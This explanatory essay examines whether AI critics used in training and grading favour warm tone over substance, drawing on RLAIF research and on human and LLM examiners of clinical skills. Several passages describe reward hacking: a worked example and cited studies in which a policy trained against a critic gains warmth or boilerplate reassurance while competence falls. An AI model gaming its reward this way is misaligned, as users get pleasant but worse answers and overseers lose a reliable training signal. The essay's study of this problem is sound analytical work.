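# Do AI critics reward affective tone over substantive task competence?

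## What AI critics do, and what would count as favouring tone over competence

An AI critic is a model that scores, ranks or comments on the work of others, usually another AI model but sometimes a person. Developers use critics to train language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), to compare finished models and to correct drafts. Some teachers and examiners use them to mark student work. People once did nearly all of this judging and still do part of it, but they are expensive. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the price of a preference judgment at a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from a strong AI model.

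The same textbook gives the rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. Human raters err in many directions, so much of their error cancels out in a large sample. One model labelling a hundred thousand pairs tends to make the same mistake throughout. A preference for friendly wording would be a mistake of this kind, and a model trained on the labels could learn it. This is the basis for the worry that AI critics favour affective tone over substantive competence. Affective tone means the emotional manner of an answer, such as warmth, empathy, praise, or their opposites. Substantive competence means how well the answer does the task, including whether it gets the facts right, asks the right questions, and offers a sound plan.

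### The forms of critic

AI feedback as a training method dates from December 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant at Anthropic to handle harmful requests without human labels for harm. Instead, they wrote a "constitution" of 16 short principles for a model to apply. They called the second half of the procedure reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a name that now covers the whole field. Anthropic still uses a similar method. In January 2026 it reported that its model Claude uses a new and much longer constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses.

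In the first half of the 2022 procedure, a model critiqued and revised its own answers. It first answered a request meant to provoke a harmful answer, such as how to break into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then prompted it to point out what was harmful in its answer, and after that to rewrite the answer. They ran this critique and revision four times per request, drawing a principle at random each time, and trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers. Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals, and large models did almost as well when they revised without a critique. An improvement that follows a critique is therefore weak evidence that the critique's content caused it. The critic can also be a separate model that coaches another one between attempts, as in the medical interviews in *Evaluating the role of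 'Constitutions' for learning from AI feedback* (Redgate, Bean and Mahdi, 2024).

The second half used pairwise preferences. A "feedback model" received a conversation, two candidate answers marked A and B, and one principle, and the researchers read off the probability it gave to each letter. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, did much the same at Google for summaries and dialogue. They found that the order of the two answers influenced the choice, so they asked twice, with the order reversed, and averaged the results to get a label such as 0.6 and 0.4. Human evaluators later compared a summariser trained on AI labels with one trained on human labels, and each won half the time. That was good evidence that AI labels could replace human ones for such tasks, but it has little bearing on tone, because evaluators who like a warm or fluent answer would not notice that a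 critic liked it too.

Preferences over pairs are awkward to train on directly, so developers usually fit a reward model to them: a model that gives any single answer a numerical score. In reinforcement learning the policy (the model in training) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The standard link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers, then

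P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

With r_A = 2 and r_B = 1, this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73, so A should win about 73 of 100 comparisons. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same result, because only the difference between the scores matters. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until the answers that won in the data get a high probability of winning.

The formula does not include the reason an answer won. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as a causal ambiguity in every example, because the label shows which answer won but not which quality decided it. The reward model has to infer the reasons from patterns across many pairs. If the more accurate answers in the data are also friendlier, a model that has learned to score friendliness will fit the data fairly well, and friendliness is easier to detect than accuracy.

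A large language model (LLM) judge needs no such fitting, because developers prompt an existing model to compare answers or grade one. In the direct version that Lee and colleagues tried, the model rated an answer from 1 to 10. The reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave to each and rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The instructions can name the quality to be graded, but this is only a partial safeguard against rewarding tone. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) reviews evidence that LLM judges often apply their own interpretation of a criterion and conflate separate qualities, such as fluency and relevance.

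Rubrics are meant to fix this by splitting the judgment into separate criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, labelled from "Essential" down to "Optional", with a further label for common pitfalls. A second model, the verifier, can then decide which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Gunjal and colleagues require that factual correctness outweigh secondary matters such as stylistic clarity, but whether it does depends on who writes the rubric. The textbook reprints a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. Its "hard rules" include conveying "a sense of intrigue and mystery", while accuracy appears only once, under the "principles", in an item about clear and well-organised writing. Even a verifier that applied this rubric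 perfectly would heavily reward atmosphere.

### Tone, style and the task

Much of the evidence on how critics respond to presentation concerns style in general, which includes length, formatting and confidence as well as emotional manner. These features can vary independently, so a long answer full of headings can still be cold. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang studied the effect of length and markdown (the code for headings, lists and bold type), which are unemotional features. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models. When Li and colleagues corrected its rankings for these features, the order of the models changed.

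Arena, the organisation behind the site, added tone in its 2025 *Sentiment Control* analysis. A language model, told to ignore how cheerful or grim the subject was, sorted the answers into five classes from "very negative" to "very positive". Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. That is a Bradley-Terry score gap of about 0.58, a little over half the gap in the worked example above. But humans cast these votes, and Arena calls the analysis observational, so the friendlier answers may also have been the better ones.

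Warmth is sometimes part of doing the task well. A doctor telling a patient that a scan shows cancer mostly needs to get the diagnosis and the treatment plan right, but also has to notice that the patient has stopped listening, acknowledge the fear, and come back to the plan when the patient can take it in. The framework for patient-centred communication that Redgate and colleagues used includes "responding to emotions" as one of its six parts, alongside gathering and providing information. A critic should mark down a flat recital of the diagnosis, but it probably shouldn't give the same drug dose a higher mark because a kind sentence precedes it, unless the patient was distressed. The right tone can also be unpleasant. On Arena, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which the analysts attributed to users who had asked for negativity, with requests like "Roast me".

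An AI critic favours tone when it gives tone more weight than the task calls for. Someone has to decide how much weight the task calls for before looking at the scores, because otherwise almost any preference for warmth can be described as either good judgment or bias.

Tone can also affect scores that are supposed to measure something else. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, define this effect as the influence of a global evaluation on evaluations of individual attributes. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1920. Nisbett and Wilson showed 118 students one of two interviews with the same Belgian lecturer, who acted warm in one and cold in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his looks and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. About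 half of the first group found his accent appealing, and nearly all of the second found it irritating. Another 34 students watched with the sound off and rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both versions, so visible differences, such as smiling more when he was warm, do not explain the gap. Few of the students who were asked thought that how much they liked him had affected their other ratings, and those who had seen the cold version believed that his accent and manner had made them dislike him.

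Nisbett and Wilson also pointed out that a correlation between two ratings cannot establish a halo, because good qualities may really occur together. A doctor who puts patients at ease, for example, may also get a fuller history from them. The same problem applies to AI critics. To find a halo, an experimenter has to change one quality while holding the other constant. Where that is impossible, researchers use statistics instead. Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measures the correlation that remains among an essay's sub-scores after a model accounts for the essay's quality. Scoring each dimension in a separate call cut that correlation in half. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) likewise has its main judges look at one criterion at a time to limit halo effects.

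### Four claims and their tests

The claim that AI critics reward tone over competence can mean at least four things, and people often cite evidence for one as evidence for another.

1. A critic scores a warmer answer higher when the substance is fixed. To test this, take one answer, write a warm and a cold version with the same facts and the same advice, and compare the scores. The hard part is the rewriting. Warmth usually adds words, so the two versions have to match in length as well, or the test measures a taste for long answers.

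2. The critic's overall verdict depends more on tone than on substance. Here the two have to conflict: a curt answer that is right against a kind one that is wrong. Correlating verdicts with tone across a pile of ordinary answers won't do. If all the answers are about equally correct, tone is most of what varies, and even a critic with a slight liking for warmth will seem to care about little else.

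3. Training against the critic changes tone more than substance. Scoring a fixed set of answers, however carefully, cannot show this. The test needs the policy's answers before and after training, some common scale for the two kinds of change, and an evaluator that took no part in the training.

4. Competence falls as tone improves. This needs a measure of competence that does not pass through the critic, such as questions with known answers or a check by experts. It also needs a comparison model that had the same amount of training without the push towards warmth, since further training can damage a model for unrelated reasons.

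Bai and colleagues observed something like the third claim in 2022. When they trained too long against their AI-derived reward, the models became harsh towards harmful requests or added boilerplate comfort, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their replies. One response did this after explaining why racial superiority is false. This evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers noticed the pattern by reading samples and gave no count, and one of the sixteen principles given to the feedback model was to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say, so they had asked for some of the warmth.

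People often treat the third claim as a consequence of the second: if training made a model warmer and no more capable, the critic must care more about warmth. That does not follow, and a small example shows why. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a measurement of any critic. Rate competence and tone from 0 to 10, and let

reward = 0.8 × competence + 0.2 × tone

This critic weights competence four times as heavily as tone. A correct but curt answer, with 9 for competence and 2 for tone, scores 7.6, while a charming but wrong one, with 2 and 9, scores 3.4. The critic passes the conflict test easily, so the second claim is false of it. But suppose the same training effort can raise either competence by 1 point or tone by 5. The competence gain adds 0.8 to the score and the tone gain adds 1.0, so training will move towards tone. With these weights, this happens whenever tone is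 more than four times as easy to improve as competence, and a reassuring phrase may well be that much easier to learn than a better diagnosis. An audit of the critic's verdicts on finished answers would not reveal this problem.

On a bounded scale, the drift towards tone is temporary. In the example, a policy that starts with 4 for tone reaches 9 after one such step, and the one remaining point is worth only 0.2, so the next step goes into competence. A researcher's findings therefore depend on when in the training she looks. A learned reward model has no fixed maximum score, so the drift could last much longer there.

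So far in the invented case, competence has stayed the same. The fourth claim holds only if improving tone lowers competence, for example because reassurance takes up room in a short answer that a warning about side effects needed. The loss can be small. If each point of tone lowers competence by 0.04 points, five points of tone lower it by 0.2 points and still bring a net reward of 0.84, more than the 0.8 available for improving competence. The reward rises while the answers get worse, even though the critic gives most of the weight to competence. If the loss were above 0.05 points of competence per point of tone, improving competence would again bring the larger reward. Researchers call it reward hacking when reward rises as answers get worse, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a version in which rubric scores went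 up as factual correctness went down.

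## Human examiners in clinical skills examinations

Medical schools have long tried to mark students' manner separately from their clinical competence. Their main instrument is the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which Harden introduced in 1975. Students rotate through short stations and carry out a set task at each, such as taking a history or examining an abdomen, while an examiner marks them against a fixed scheme. Researchers have studied these examiners closely, sometimes using actors who vary one quality of a performance and keep the rest the same. This work shows how expert human raters respond to warmth, and it provides a baseline for AI critics because language models now score these examinations too.

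### A station and its marks

In a family medicine OSCE in Riyadh, a final-year student has ten minutes with a simulated patient, someone trained to act out a particular complaint. A physician watches and gives up to five marks each for knowledge, clinical competence, empathy and communication skills. Mahmoud (2024), in *Investigating the Use of Simulated Patient Ratings in Objective Structured Clinical Examinations*, had the simulated patients mark the students as well. Across 72 students who each sat four stations, the physicians' and patients' total marks correlated moderately, at 0.53. The patients were less confident marking knowledge, and one worried about being "conned by a confident student". Another said that not wanting to go back to a student had affected the grade, though the student might have known her stuff.

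Marks like these are global ratings, in which the rater judges the quality of a whole performance or a whole domain. The alternative is a checklist of things the student should say or do, and many schools combine the two. *Standardized examinees* (Zimmermann and Kadmon, 2020) describes a surgical OSCE at Heidelberg in which each station has five items worth up to five points each, and students need 17 of the 25 points to pass. At the station on diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel, four items cover the history, the possible diagnoses, the choice of tests, and what the student tells the patient about the next steps. The fifth is social competence, which includes a proper introduction and eye contact. Heidelberg chose in advance to give manner about a fifth of the marks, so an examiner who awards them according to the form is not showing a bias towards warmth.

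### Strict and lenient examiners

The best-documented examiner effect is a difference in strictness, which has little to do with warmth. The literature calls strict examiners hawks and lenient ones doves. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* (Chong, Taylor and colleagues, 2017), a review of 51 articles, reports that strictness or leniency has accounted for as much as 45% of the variance in scores. That figure comes from a study of communication scores in a six-station OSCE. When the researchers in that study corrected the scores for each examiner's severity, 11% of the candidates moved across the line between pass and fail. Elsewhere the review gives a figure of up to 29%.

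Communication scores may be especially open to examiner bias. In *Examiner seniority and experience are associated with bias when scoring communication*, Chong, Taylor and colleagues (2018) studied second-year examinations at the University of New South Wales, with 517 students and 237 examiners. Each station had four criteria for general communication, three for history taking and two for physical examination, and each grade was worth 3, 5, 7 or 9 marks out of 10. Junior doctors gave higher marks than senior doctors, by 0.16 for general communication and 0.18 for history taking. The gap for physical examination was 0.07, too small to distinguish from chance. Examiners who had examined more than five times gave marks for general communication that were 0.14 lower than those from first-time examiners and 0.21 lower than those from examiners on their second to fifth time.

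These differences are small. Adjacent grades are two marks apart, so junior doctors would produce a gap of 0.16 by raising about one grade in twelve by one step. The contrast between communication and physical examination is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the physical examination gap runs from −0.08 to 0.22, which includes the gaps found for communication. Physical examination had only two criteria, so its scores were noisier. Chong and colleagues argue, plausibly, that an accepted procedure for examining a patient leaves less room for taste than a conversation does, but these data can't establish that.

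Experience does not always make examiners stricter. Zimmermann and Kadmon had ten experienced and ten inexperienced examiners mark videos of students who had rehearsed a borderline performance that should have earned about 17 points. The experienced examiners gave 15.15 points on average, and the inexperienced ones gave 13.50.

The performances an examiner has just seen can affect grades far more than seniority does. *Examiners tend to grade relative to work already seen* (UBC News, 2012) describes an experiment in which physician educators in England and Wales graded videos of new doctors who followed good, borderline or poor scripts. Educators who had just watched poor performances gave the borderline doctors grades 30 to 100% better, depending on the case, than those who had just watched good ones.

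This is mostly noise. A strict examiner marks down warm and cold students alike, and a student who meets six or more examiners will probably meet some lenient ones.

### Halo between manner and content

Chong and colleagues list good interpersonal skills among the factors likely to raise a student's OSCE marks. That alone isn't evidence of a halo effect, because the examination awards marks for interpersonal skills.

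Four students at Heidelberg rehearsed a diverticulitis station, two at an excellent level and two at a borderline level. All four learned to show the same social competence, but the twenty examiners gave the excellent students 4.80 out of 5 for it and the borderline students 4.13. The students' medical performance influenced the ratings of their manner, and experienced examiners were as susceptible to this halo effect as inexperienced ones. The concern about AI critics is the reverse, that manner will influence ratings of content.

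Some of the gap may have been fair marking. The borderline scripts called for hesitant answers in places, and Zimmermann and Kadmon noticed that students occasionally overdid the hesitation. An examiner could reasonably count that against a student's manner. A difference in natural charm could also have contributed, because only two people played each level.

The clearest medical experiment on whether a doctor's manner affects ratings of competence used members of the public. In *Empathic nonverbal behavior increases ratings of both warmth and competence*, Kraft-Todd, Reinero and colleagues (2017) recruited 1,377 Americans online and asked them to imagine being a patient. Everyone read the same short conversation beside six photographs of a doctor. In one version, the doctor made eye contact, sat at the patient's level, touched the patient and looked concerned. In the other, the same doctor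 sat behind a barrier, looking away with a closed posture. On a five-point scale, the empathic body language raised ratings of warmth from 2.28 to 3.73 (about 1.5 standard deviations) and ratings of competence from 3.21 to 3.64 (about 0.6). A white coat, included as a sign of competence, had no significant effect on any measure.

The result could have gone the other way, since psychologists have found in other settings that people sometimes assume the friendlier of two people is less able. Kraft-Todd and colleagues suggest that patients now see empathy as part of a doctor's competence, in which case some of the rise would not be an error.

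Nisbett and Wilson's distinction between weak and strong halo effects gives another reason not to apply the result to examiners. In a weak halo effect, people who know little about a quality guess at it from their general impression. In a strong one, the impression changes their judgment of a quality they have enough information to judge independently. Twelve lines of dialogue give little information about a doctor's medical ability, so the online raters were probably guessing. An examiner who hears a student work through a diagnosis has much less need to guess.

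Two studies of teachers bear on the same question. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, students who were told that a lecturer was warm judged him a more effective teacher than students who were told he was cold, so the label alone affected their judgment. Nisbett and Wilson's warm and cold interviews don't really show this, though they are often cited for it, because the researchers reported no rating of the lecturer's teaching ability. Such a rating would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the two interviews described different teaching. The warm lecturer welcomed discussion and mixed objective questions with ones that required thought, while the cold one allowed little discussion and set weekly multiple-choice quizzes.

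Suppose, though, that examiners did have a halo from manner to content of the size that the online raters showed. Competence there rose by 0.43 points while warmth rose by 1.45, a leak of about 30%. On a form like Heidelberg's, with one item for manner and four for content, a student who improved by one point in manner would then gain

1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 points

instead of the one point she had earned. A student who improved by one point on each content item would gain at least 4. The halo would more than double the return on a pleasant manner, enough to rescue some borderline students, and content would still count for more. The leak would have to reach 75% before a point of manner was worth as much as a point on everything else. This is only arithmetic with a borrowed number, but it shows why a halo is not evidence that examiners put warmth above content.

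### First impressions

Warmth might have a larger effect if it shaped the examiner's first impression. A student greets the patient before showing any medical knowledge, and an examiner who liked the greeting could mark everything afterwards more generously. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings* found only four studies of first impressions in OSCE-like examinations.

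In *The Influence of First Impressions on Subsequent Ratings within an OSCE Station* (Wood, Chan and colleagues, 2017), actors re-enacted how six real trainees took a patient's history. Twenty-three physician examiners rated each performance after 60 seconds and again at the end. The correlation between the two ratings ranged from 0.05 to 0.56 and was significant for three of the six trainees. Even those three correlations don't prove bias, because the first minute is a real sample of the performance, and a good examiner's early and late ratings should agree to some extent.

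Changing the quality of a performance partway through is a better test of whether first impressions last. In *Implicit versus explicit first impressions in performance-based assessment* (2023), 45 physicians watched learners who started well and got worse, started badly and improved, or stayed the same. About half of the physicians gave an early rating. Their average rating fell from 5.94 to 3.02 for learners who got worse and rose from 2.44 to 3.96 for those who improved. The learners who got worse therefore finished with lower ratings than those who improved, which is hard to reconcile with a first impression that shapes every later judgement. The physicians who gave no early rating reached similar final scores, so having to state an impression didn't explain the result.

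Examiners may not revise their impressions equally for everyone. In *Adjustment of Assessors' First Impressions Differs by Student Ethnicity*, Steinmann, Otto and colleagues (2025) showed 81 physicians near-identical videos of students played by actresses of Dutch, Turkish or Moroccan origin. First impressions did not differ significantly by ethnicity, but as the performances changed, the physicians adjusted their ratings of the minority students more, both up and down. None of these experiments varied warmth separately from skill, so they suggest that first impressions in general have limited influence but don't show how long an impression based on warmth lasts.

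### Whether examiners put manner first

Some examiners seem to base their overall verdict more on how a student comes across than on the medicine. Gingerich, Ramlo and colleagues (2017), in *Inter-rater variability as mutual disagreement*, had physicians rate videos of clinical encounters and then sort statements about each performance by how well they matched their impression. The physicians fell into groups with distinct points of view, some centred on rapport, some on medical expertise and some on both, and their ratings differed by group. They disagreed mostly about what mattered in a performance, and rarely about what a particular behaviour meant.

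Li, Kurahashi and colleagues (2024) found a sharper split among palliative care physicians, who value good conversation. In *When words are your scalpel, what and how information is exchanged*, the physicians watched the same learner and judged how ready she was to work with less supervision. They named similar strengths and weaknesses, but those who thought she wasn't ready tended to focus on what information she exchanged and treated her omissions as gaps. Those who thought she was ready tended to focus on how she exchanged it, and attributed the same omissions to personal style or sound clinical judgment.

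This is the closest the clinical studies come to supporting the stronger claim, and it applies to one group of assessors in a specialty where manner matters unusually much. It also relies on the assessors' own explanations. A physician who had already decided that the learner was ready might have called the omissions a matter of style to justify that decision, and Nisbett and Wilson's students were poor judges of what had influenced their ratings. The assessors were surprised and concerned when they saw how much their judgments differed.

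*The Doctor Fox Lecture* (Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly, 1973) is often cited as evidence that charm beats substance, but it could not compare the effects of delivery and content because no group heard a duller talk or a more substantial one. The researchers introduced a professional actor as "Dr Fox" and had him give a funny, engaging and meaningless talk on game theory and medical education. The audiences of psychiatrists, psychologists, social work educators and administrators rated him extremely favourably, and nine people said they had read his publications (Education Week, 2014). The researchers concluded that student satisfaction may reflect little more than an illusion of having learned. Peer and Babad (2014) repeated the study in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* and rejected that conclusion, because their audiences also enjoyed the lecture but did not believe they had learned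 anything from it.

A later experiment varied both manner and substance. According to the abstract reprinted in Discover's *Boys and girls, please open your textbooks to page 69*, 207 students saw lectures that differed in how "seductive" the delivery was and how much content they covered, then rated the lecture and took a 26-item test. The ratings reflected the amount of content when the delivery was dull but not when it was seductive, although students who got more content did better on the test. An attractive manner therefore did keep substance from affecting the ratings. However, students who saw the seductive lectures also scored higher on the test, so their liking for the delivery was partly justified. They were also giving opinions without a marking scheme, and a lively delivery is not quite the same as a warm one.

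None of these experiments shows that clinical examiners as a group give more weight to warmth than to medical content, because none compared a kind student who misses the diagnosis with a curt one who gets it right.

### Checklists and global ratings

Examiners make mistakes even when they use a checklist, where a student's charm should not affect the score for an item such as whether she asked about allergies. In the Heidelberg rehearsals, one examiner gave no credit for answers that a student had given, and another credited a student with something that the simulated patient had said.

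The traditional objection to checklists is that they reward thoroughness over expertise. An experienced doctor may reach the diagnosis in a few well-chosen questions and leave half of the boxes empty. The best-known support for this view is *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999), and many medical educators came to prefer global ratings for that reason. The evidence was narrow and came mainly from two psychiatry stations. Wood and Pugh re-examined the question across 27 stations with internal medicine trainees in their first four years. Both kinds of score rose equally with training in 13 stations, and global ratings rose while checklist scores did not in only one.

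So a school may lose less by using checklists than people had thought, at least for trainees at that stage. Global ratings also depend more than checklists on who is marking. Chong and colleagues report that trained examiners who are not physicians agree well with physicians on checklists, but misclassify up to 25% of students when deciding who passes. These examiners may lack the medical knowledge to see why a line of questioning was clever. Examiners without that knowledge have more reason to rely on a student's manner, though these studies did not test whether they do.

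### Manner as a clinical skill

When examiners are suspected of being too easily charmed, medical educators can fairly reply that communication is part of a doctor's job. Mahmoud notes that poor communication is the most common cause of patient complaints. Complaints are an imperfect measure of competence, since patients can recognise rudeness more easily than a missed diagnosis, but they show that patients care about how doctors talk to them.

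A doctor's manner may also affect health directly. The review *When Your Doctor "Gets It" and "Gets You"* describes a trial in which Rakel and colleagues randomly assigned people with a cold to a standard or an enhanced visit. The enhanced visit made the colds shorter and milder. It included more empathy, but also more education about the illness and more positive expectations of recovery, so the trial doesn't show that empathy alone caused the improvement.

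This reply justifies the marks that a station sets aside for communication, but not a halo effect, in which a student's kindness also raises their marks for other skills.

Students also adapt to what the examination rewards, and this doesn't always make them warmer. Mahmoud reports that the National Board of Medical Examiners in the United States found that biomedical content dominated its licensing examination, and that trainees concentrated on gathering detailed information and planning treatment at the expense of a patient-centred style. In Riyadh, where empathy had its own five marks, one of the six simulated patients Mahmoud interviewed called the students' questions about concerns and expectations "a charade for the examiner". The patients said students asked these questions, as they had learned to do, but rarely let patients finish answering.

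## Language models as examiners of clinical interviews and essays

Language models now mark some of the clinical encounters that only physicians used to mark. Researchers usually test these models by comparing their marks with a human's. A few also apply statistics that educational testers developed to measure strictness and halo effects in human examiners. Researchers can use these methods to tell whether a model marks as a human would. The methods are much less useful for telling whether it gives too much credit for a pleasant manner, although they do put an upper bound on that effect.

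### Information gathering and communication in Beijing

At Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing, 92 fourth-year students each had up to 15 minutes to interview a simulated patient, voiced by an AI system, with a fever, diarrhoea or a cough. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), one of ten faculty members marked each student, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, marked all 92. The faculty members and the model gave up to 50 points for information gathering, using a checklist of about 40 items, and up to 50 for communication, using ten weighted criteria. The researchers had already tuned the model's instructions on 45 older records.

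The median total was 93 from the model and 94 from the faculty. Similar averages can hide disagreement about individual students, so the researchers also calculated the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the students:

ICC = student variance / (student variance + rater variance + leftover variance)

Rater variance comes from one rater being stricter than another with every student, and leftover variance comes from raters disagreeing about particular students. An intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 1 means identical marks, and researchers commonly call anything below 0.5 poor. The ICC was 0.54 for information gathering and 0.29 for communication.

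Gao and colleagues suggest that rapport and empathy depend on nuances that language models may not pick up. That may be true, but a simpler explanation for the low ICC for communication is that the faculty gave the students very similar marks. Half of these marks lay between 47 and 49 out of 50, and their standard deviation was 1.5, against 3.0 for the model's. An ICC falls when students differ less, even if the raters disagree by just as many points. For example, if rater and leftover variance total 4, the ICC is 12/16, or 0.75, when the students' own variance is 12, but 2/6, or 0.33, when it is 2. In Beijing, the limits that should contain 95% of the differences between faculty and model spanned about 6 points for communication and 10 for information gathering, so in points the model was no further from the faculty on communication than on information gathering. When Gao and colleagues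 adjusted the ICC for the total mark to allow for the narrow range, it rose from 0.51 to about 0.72.

The faculty marks were also an inconsistent standard. Differences in examiners' strictness made up 52% of the unexplained variance in communication marks and 23% in information gathering. The communication criteria included clinical reasoning, the appropriateness of the questions and summarising, as well as "humanistic care", so a model's communication marks could differ from the faculty's even if their ratings of warmth were the same.

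Gao and colleagues' figures indicate that the model gave relatively lower marks to weaker performers, although they write that these marks were relatively higher. The direction matters because a critic swayed by polite conversation might well be lenient toward a poor interview. The difference between the marks, defined as the faculty's minus the model's, shrinks as marks rise, with a slope of −0.55. The model's lowest total was 77, and the faculty's was 84. Most of this pattern probably comes from the model using more of the scale. The slope was steepest for communication (−0.94), where the faculty's marks were closely bunched, and close to zero for information gathering, where the two spreads were nearly equal.

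### Strict models and lenient educators in Japan

Hirosawa, Yokose and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Between Reasoning-Oriented Generative AI Models and Clinical Educators*, found much larger differences at Dokkyo Medical University. Twenty residents, all in their first two years after qualifying, each completed a station on abdominal pain and another on chest pain. They interviewed the patient and then presented their assessment and plan. Two clinical educators marked the 40 transcripts from 1 to 6 in six domains and settled their disagreements by discussion. GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3.0 Pro marked the same transcripts without seeing any worked examples. The mean marks were:

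| Domain | Educators | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient care and communication | 5.25 | 4.08 | 4.43 |
| History taking | 5.10 | 3.83 | 4.38 |
| Physical examination | 5.45 | 3.90 | 4.08 |
| Accuracy and organisation of information | 5.05 | 3.83 | 4.05 |
| Clinical reasoning | 5.03 | 3.50 | 4.05 |
| Management | 5.20 | 2.93 | 3.58 |
| Overall | 5.18 | 3.68 | 4.09 |

Both models graded more strictly than the educators in every area, and most strictly on management. GPT-5.2 scored residents 1.17 points below the educators on communication and 2.27 below on management. For Gemini the gaps were 0.82 and 1.62. The models took more marks off residents with thin plans than the educators did, so they were not forgiving weak substance, although their smaller gap on communication could be read as favouring tone.

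The wording of the rubric may explain much of this. For management, an appropriate but unspecific plan earns a 3, and a 5 requires specific, properly prioritised plans. On a literal reading, a resident who briefly mentions a sensible plan should get about a 3, which is close to GPT-5.2's average. The educators may instead have judged whether the resident could work safely under supervision. Hirosawa and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, but they could not check it because they collected only the models' scores, not their reasons.

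The models agreed very poorly with the educators' final marks, with an ICC of 0.04 for GPT-5.2 and 0.22 for Gemini. But the two educators' ICC with each other was only 0.14 before their discussion. They never gave a transcript the same overall mark, and they differed by more than a point on more than half of the transcripts. This form of ICC counts a constant gap in strictness as disagreement, whereas a rank correlation ignores it. Gemini's rank correlation with the educators was 0.62, compared with 0.31 for GPT-5.2. So Gemini ranked the transcripts largely as the educators did, but marked them all about a point lower.

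An earlier study by the same group fits the suspicion about tone much better. In *The Validity of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Medical Students* (Yokose, Hirosawa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 marked 11 fifth-year students. Its median marks were 5 for clinical reasoning and 6 for management, while the physicians' median was 4 for each. For communication, both medians were 5. Taken alone, these results suggest that GPT-4 marks communication about right but is too generous on clinical reasoning and management.

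The later results contradict that as a general description of AI examiners. They don't prove that newer models are stricter, because the students, rubric and prompt changed as well. The physicians in the earlier study also watched videos, while GPT-4 had only the transcripts and the students' notes. Strictness can also change sharply from one version of a model to the next. Sunkavalli's audit of essay scoring found that moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average mark by 133 points out of 1,000, and that moving from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. A finding that an AI examiner overrates clinical reasoning may therefore not hold for the next version of the model.

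### Checklists and communication skills

A checklist leaves a marker less room for taste. Nolan and Burke (2026), in *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, gave ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and a physician the transcripts of 12 medical students interviewing a patient with chest pain. Each rater marked 55 items of history as present or absent, then did the same for 19 items in the student's assessment, plan and counselling. On the history, both models' agreement with the physician reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. On the other 19 items, ChatGPT reached 0.62 and Gemini 0.64.

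These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a student's charm could have affected the marks. With about two thirds of the history items present, a kappa of 0.89 means that ChatGPT and the physician agreed on about 95% of them, so they differed on fewer than three of the 55 items per student. Even if charm had caused all of those differences, it could have moved the history mark by only about 5%. They also differed on about three items per student in the assessment and plan, but that section had only 19 items, so charm could have moved its mark more. The estimate assumes that charm did not also sway the physician. Nolan and Burke also scored only whether a student had covered each item, so a student who asked about allergies rudely would have earned the same mark as one who asked kindly.

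ChatGPT and Gemini gave almost the same marks, but their narrative comments differed more. The reviewers noted that ChatGPT's comments focused on the structure of the student's communication and on practical suggestions, while Gemini's focused on diagnostic reasoning, scientific accuracy and counselling. A student may therefore try to improve different things depending on which model gives the feedback. This comparison was informal, and both models were among the reviewers.

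In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment*, Hasan, Epstein and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 read transcripts and rate doctors separately on three skills: empowering the patient, being explicit and showing empathy. Its overall ratings ranked third of six for correlation with everyone else's, within the range of the human raters. But its correlation with the average human rating was 0.80 for empowering, 0.67 for empathy and only 0.43 for being explicit. All ten model settings the researchers tried did worst on being explicit, and the researchers do not know why.

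This is almost the reverse of the result in Beijing, where the model agreed with faculty more on the facts a student gathered than on communication. Being explicit is a communication skill rather than a measure of medical knowledge, but it is closer to the substance of a consultation than empathy is. A critic that recognises empathy more reliably than clarity could give learners better feedback on empathy. When 59 clinicians and students each completed two practice sessions with feedback, GPT-5.4's ratings rose by 0.107 for empathy and by a statistically insignificant 0.014 for being explicit. Students who trained with AI feedback in *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (2026) also outperformed a control group most in expressing empathy. Hasan and colleagues had no control group, and they note that the model's weaker agreement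 on explicitness may have hidden some progress in that skill.

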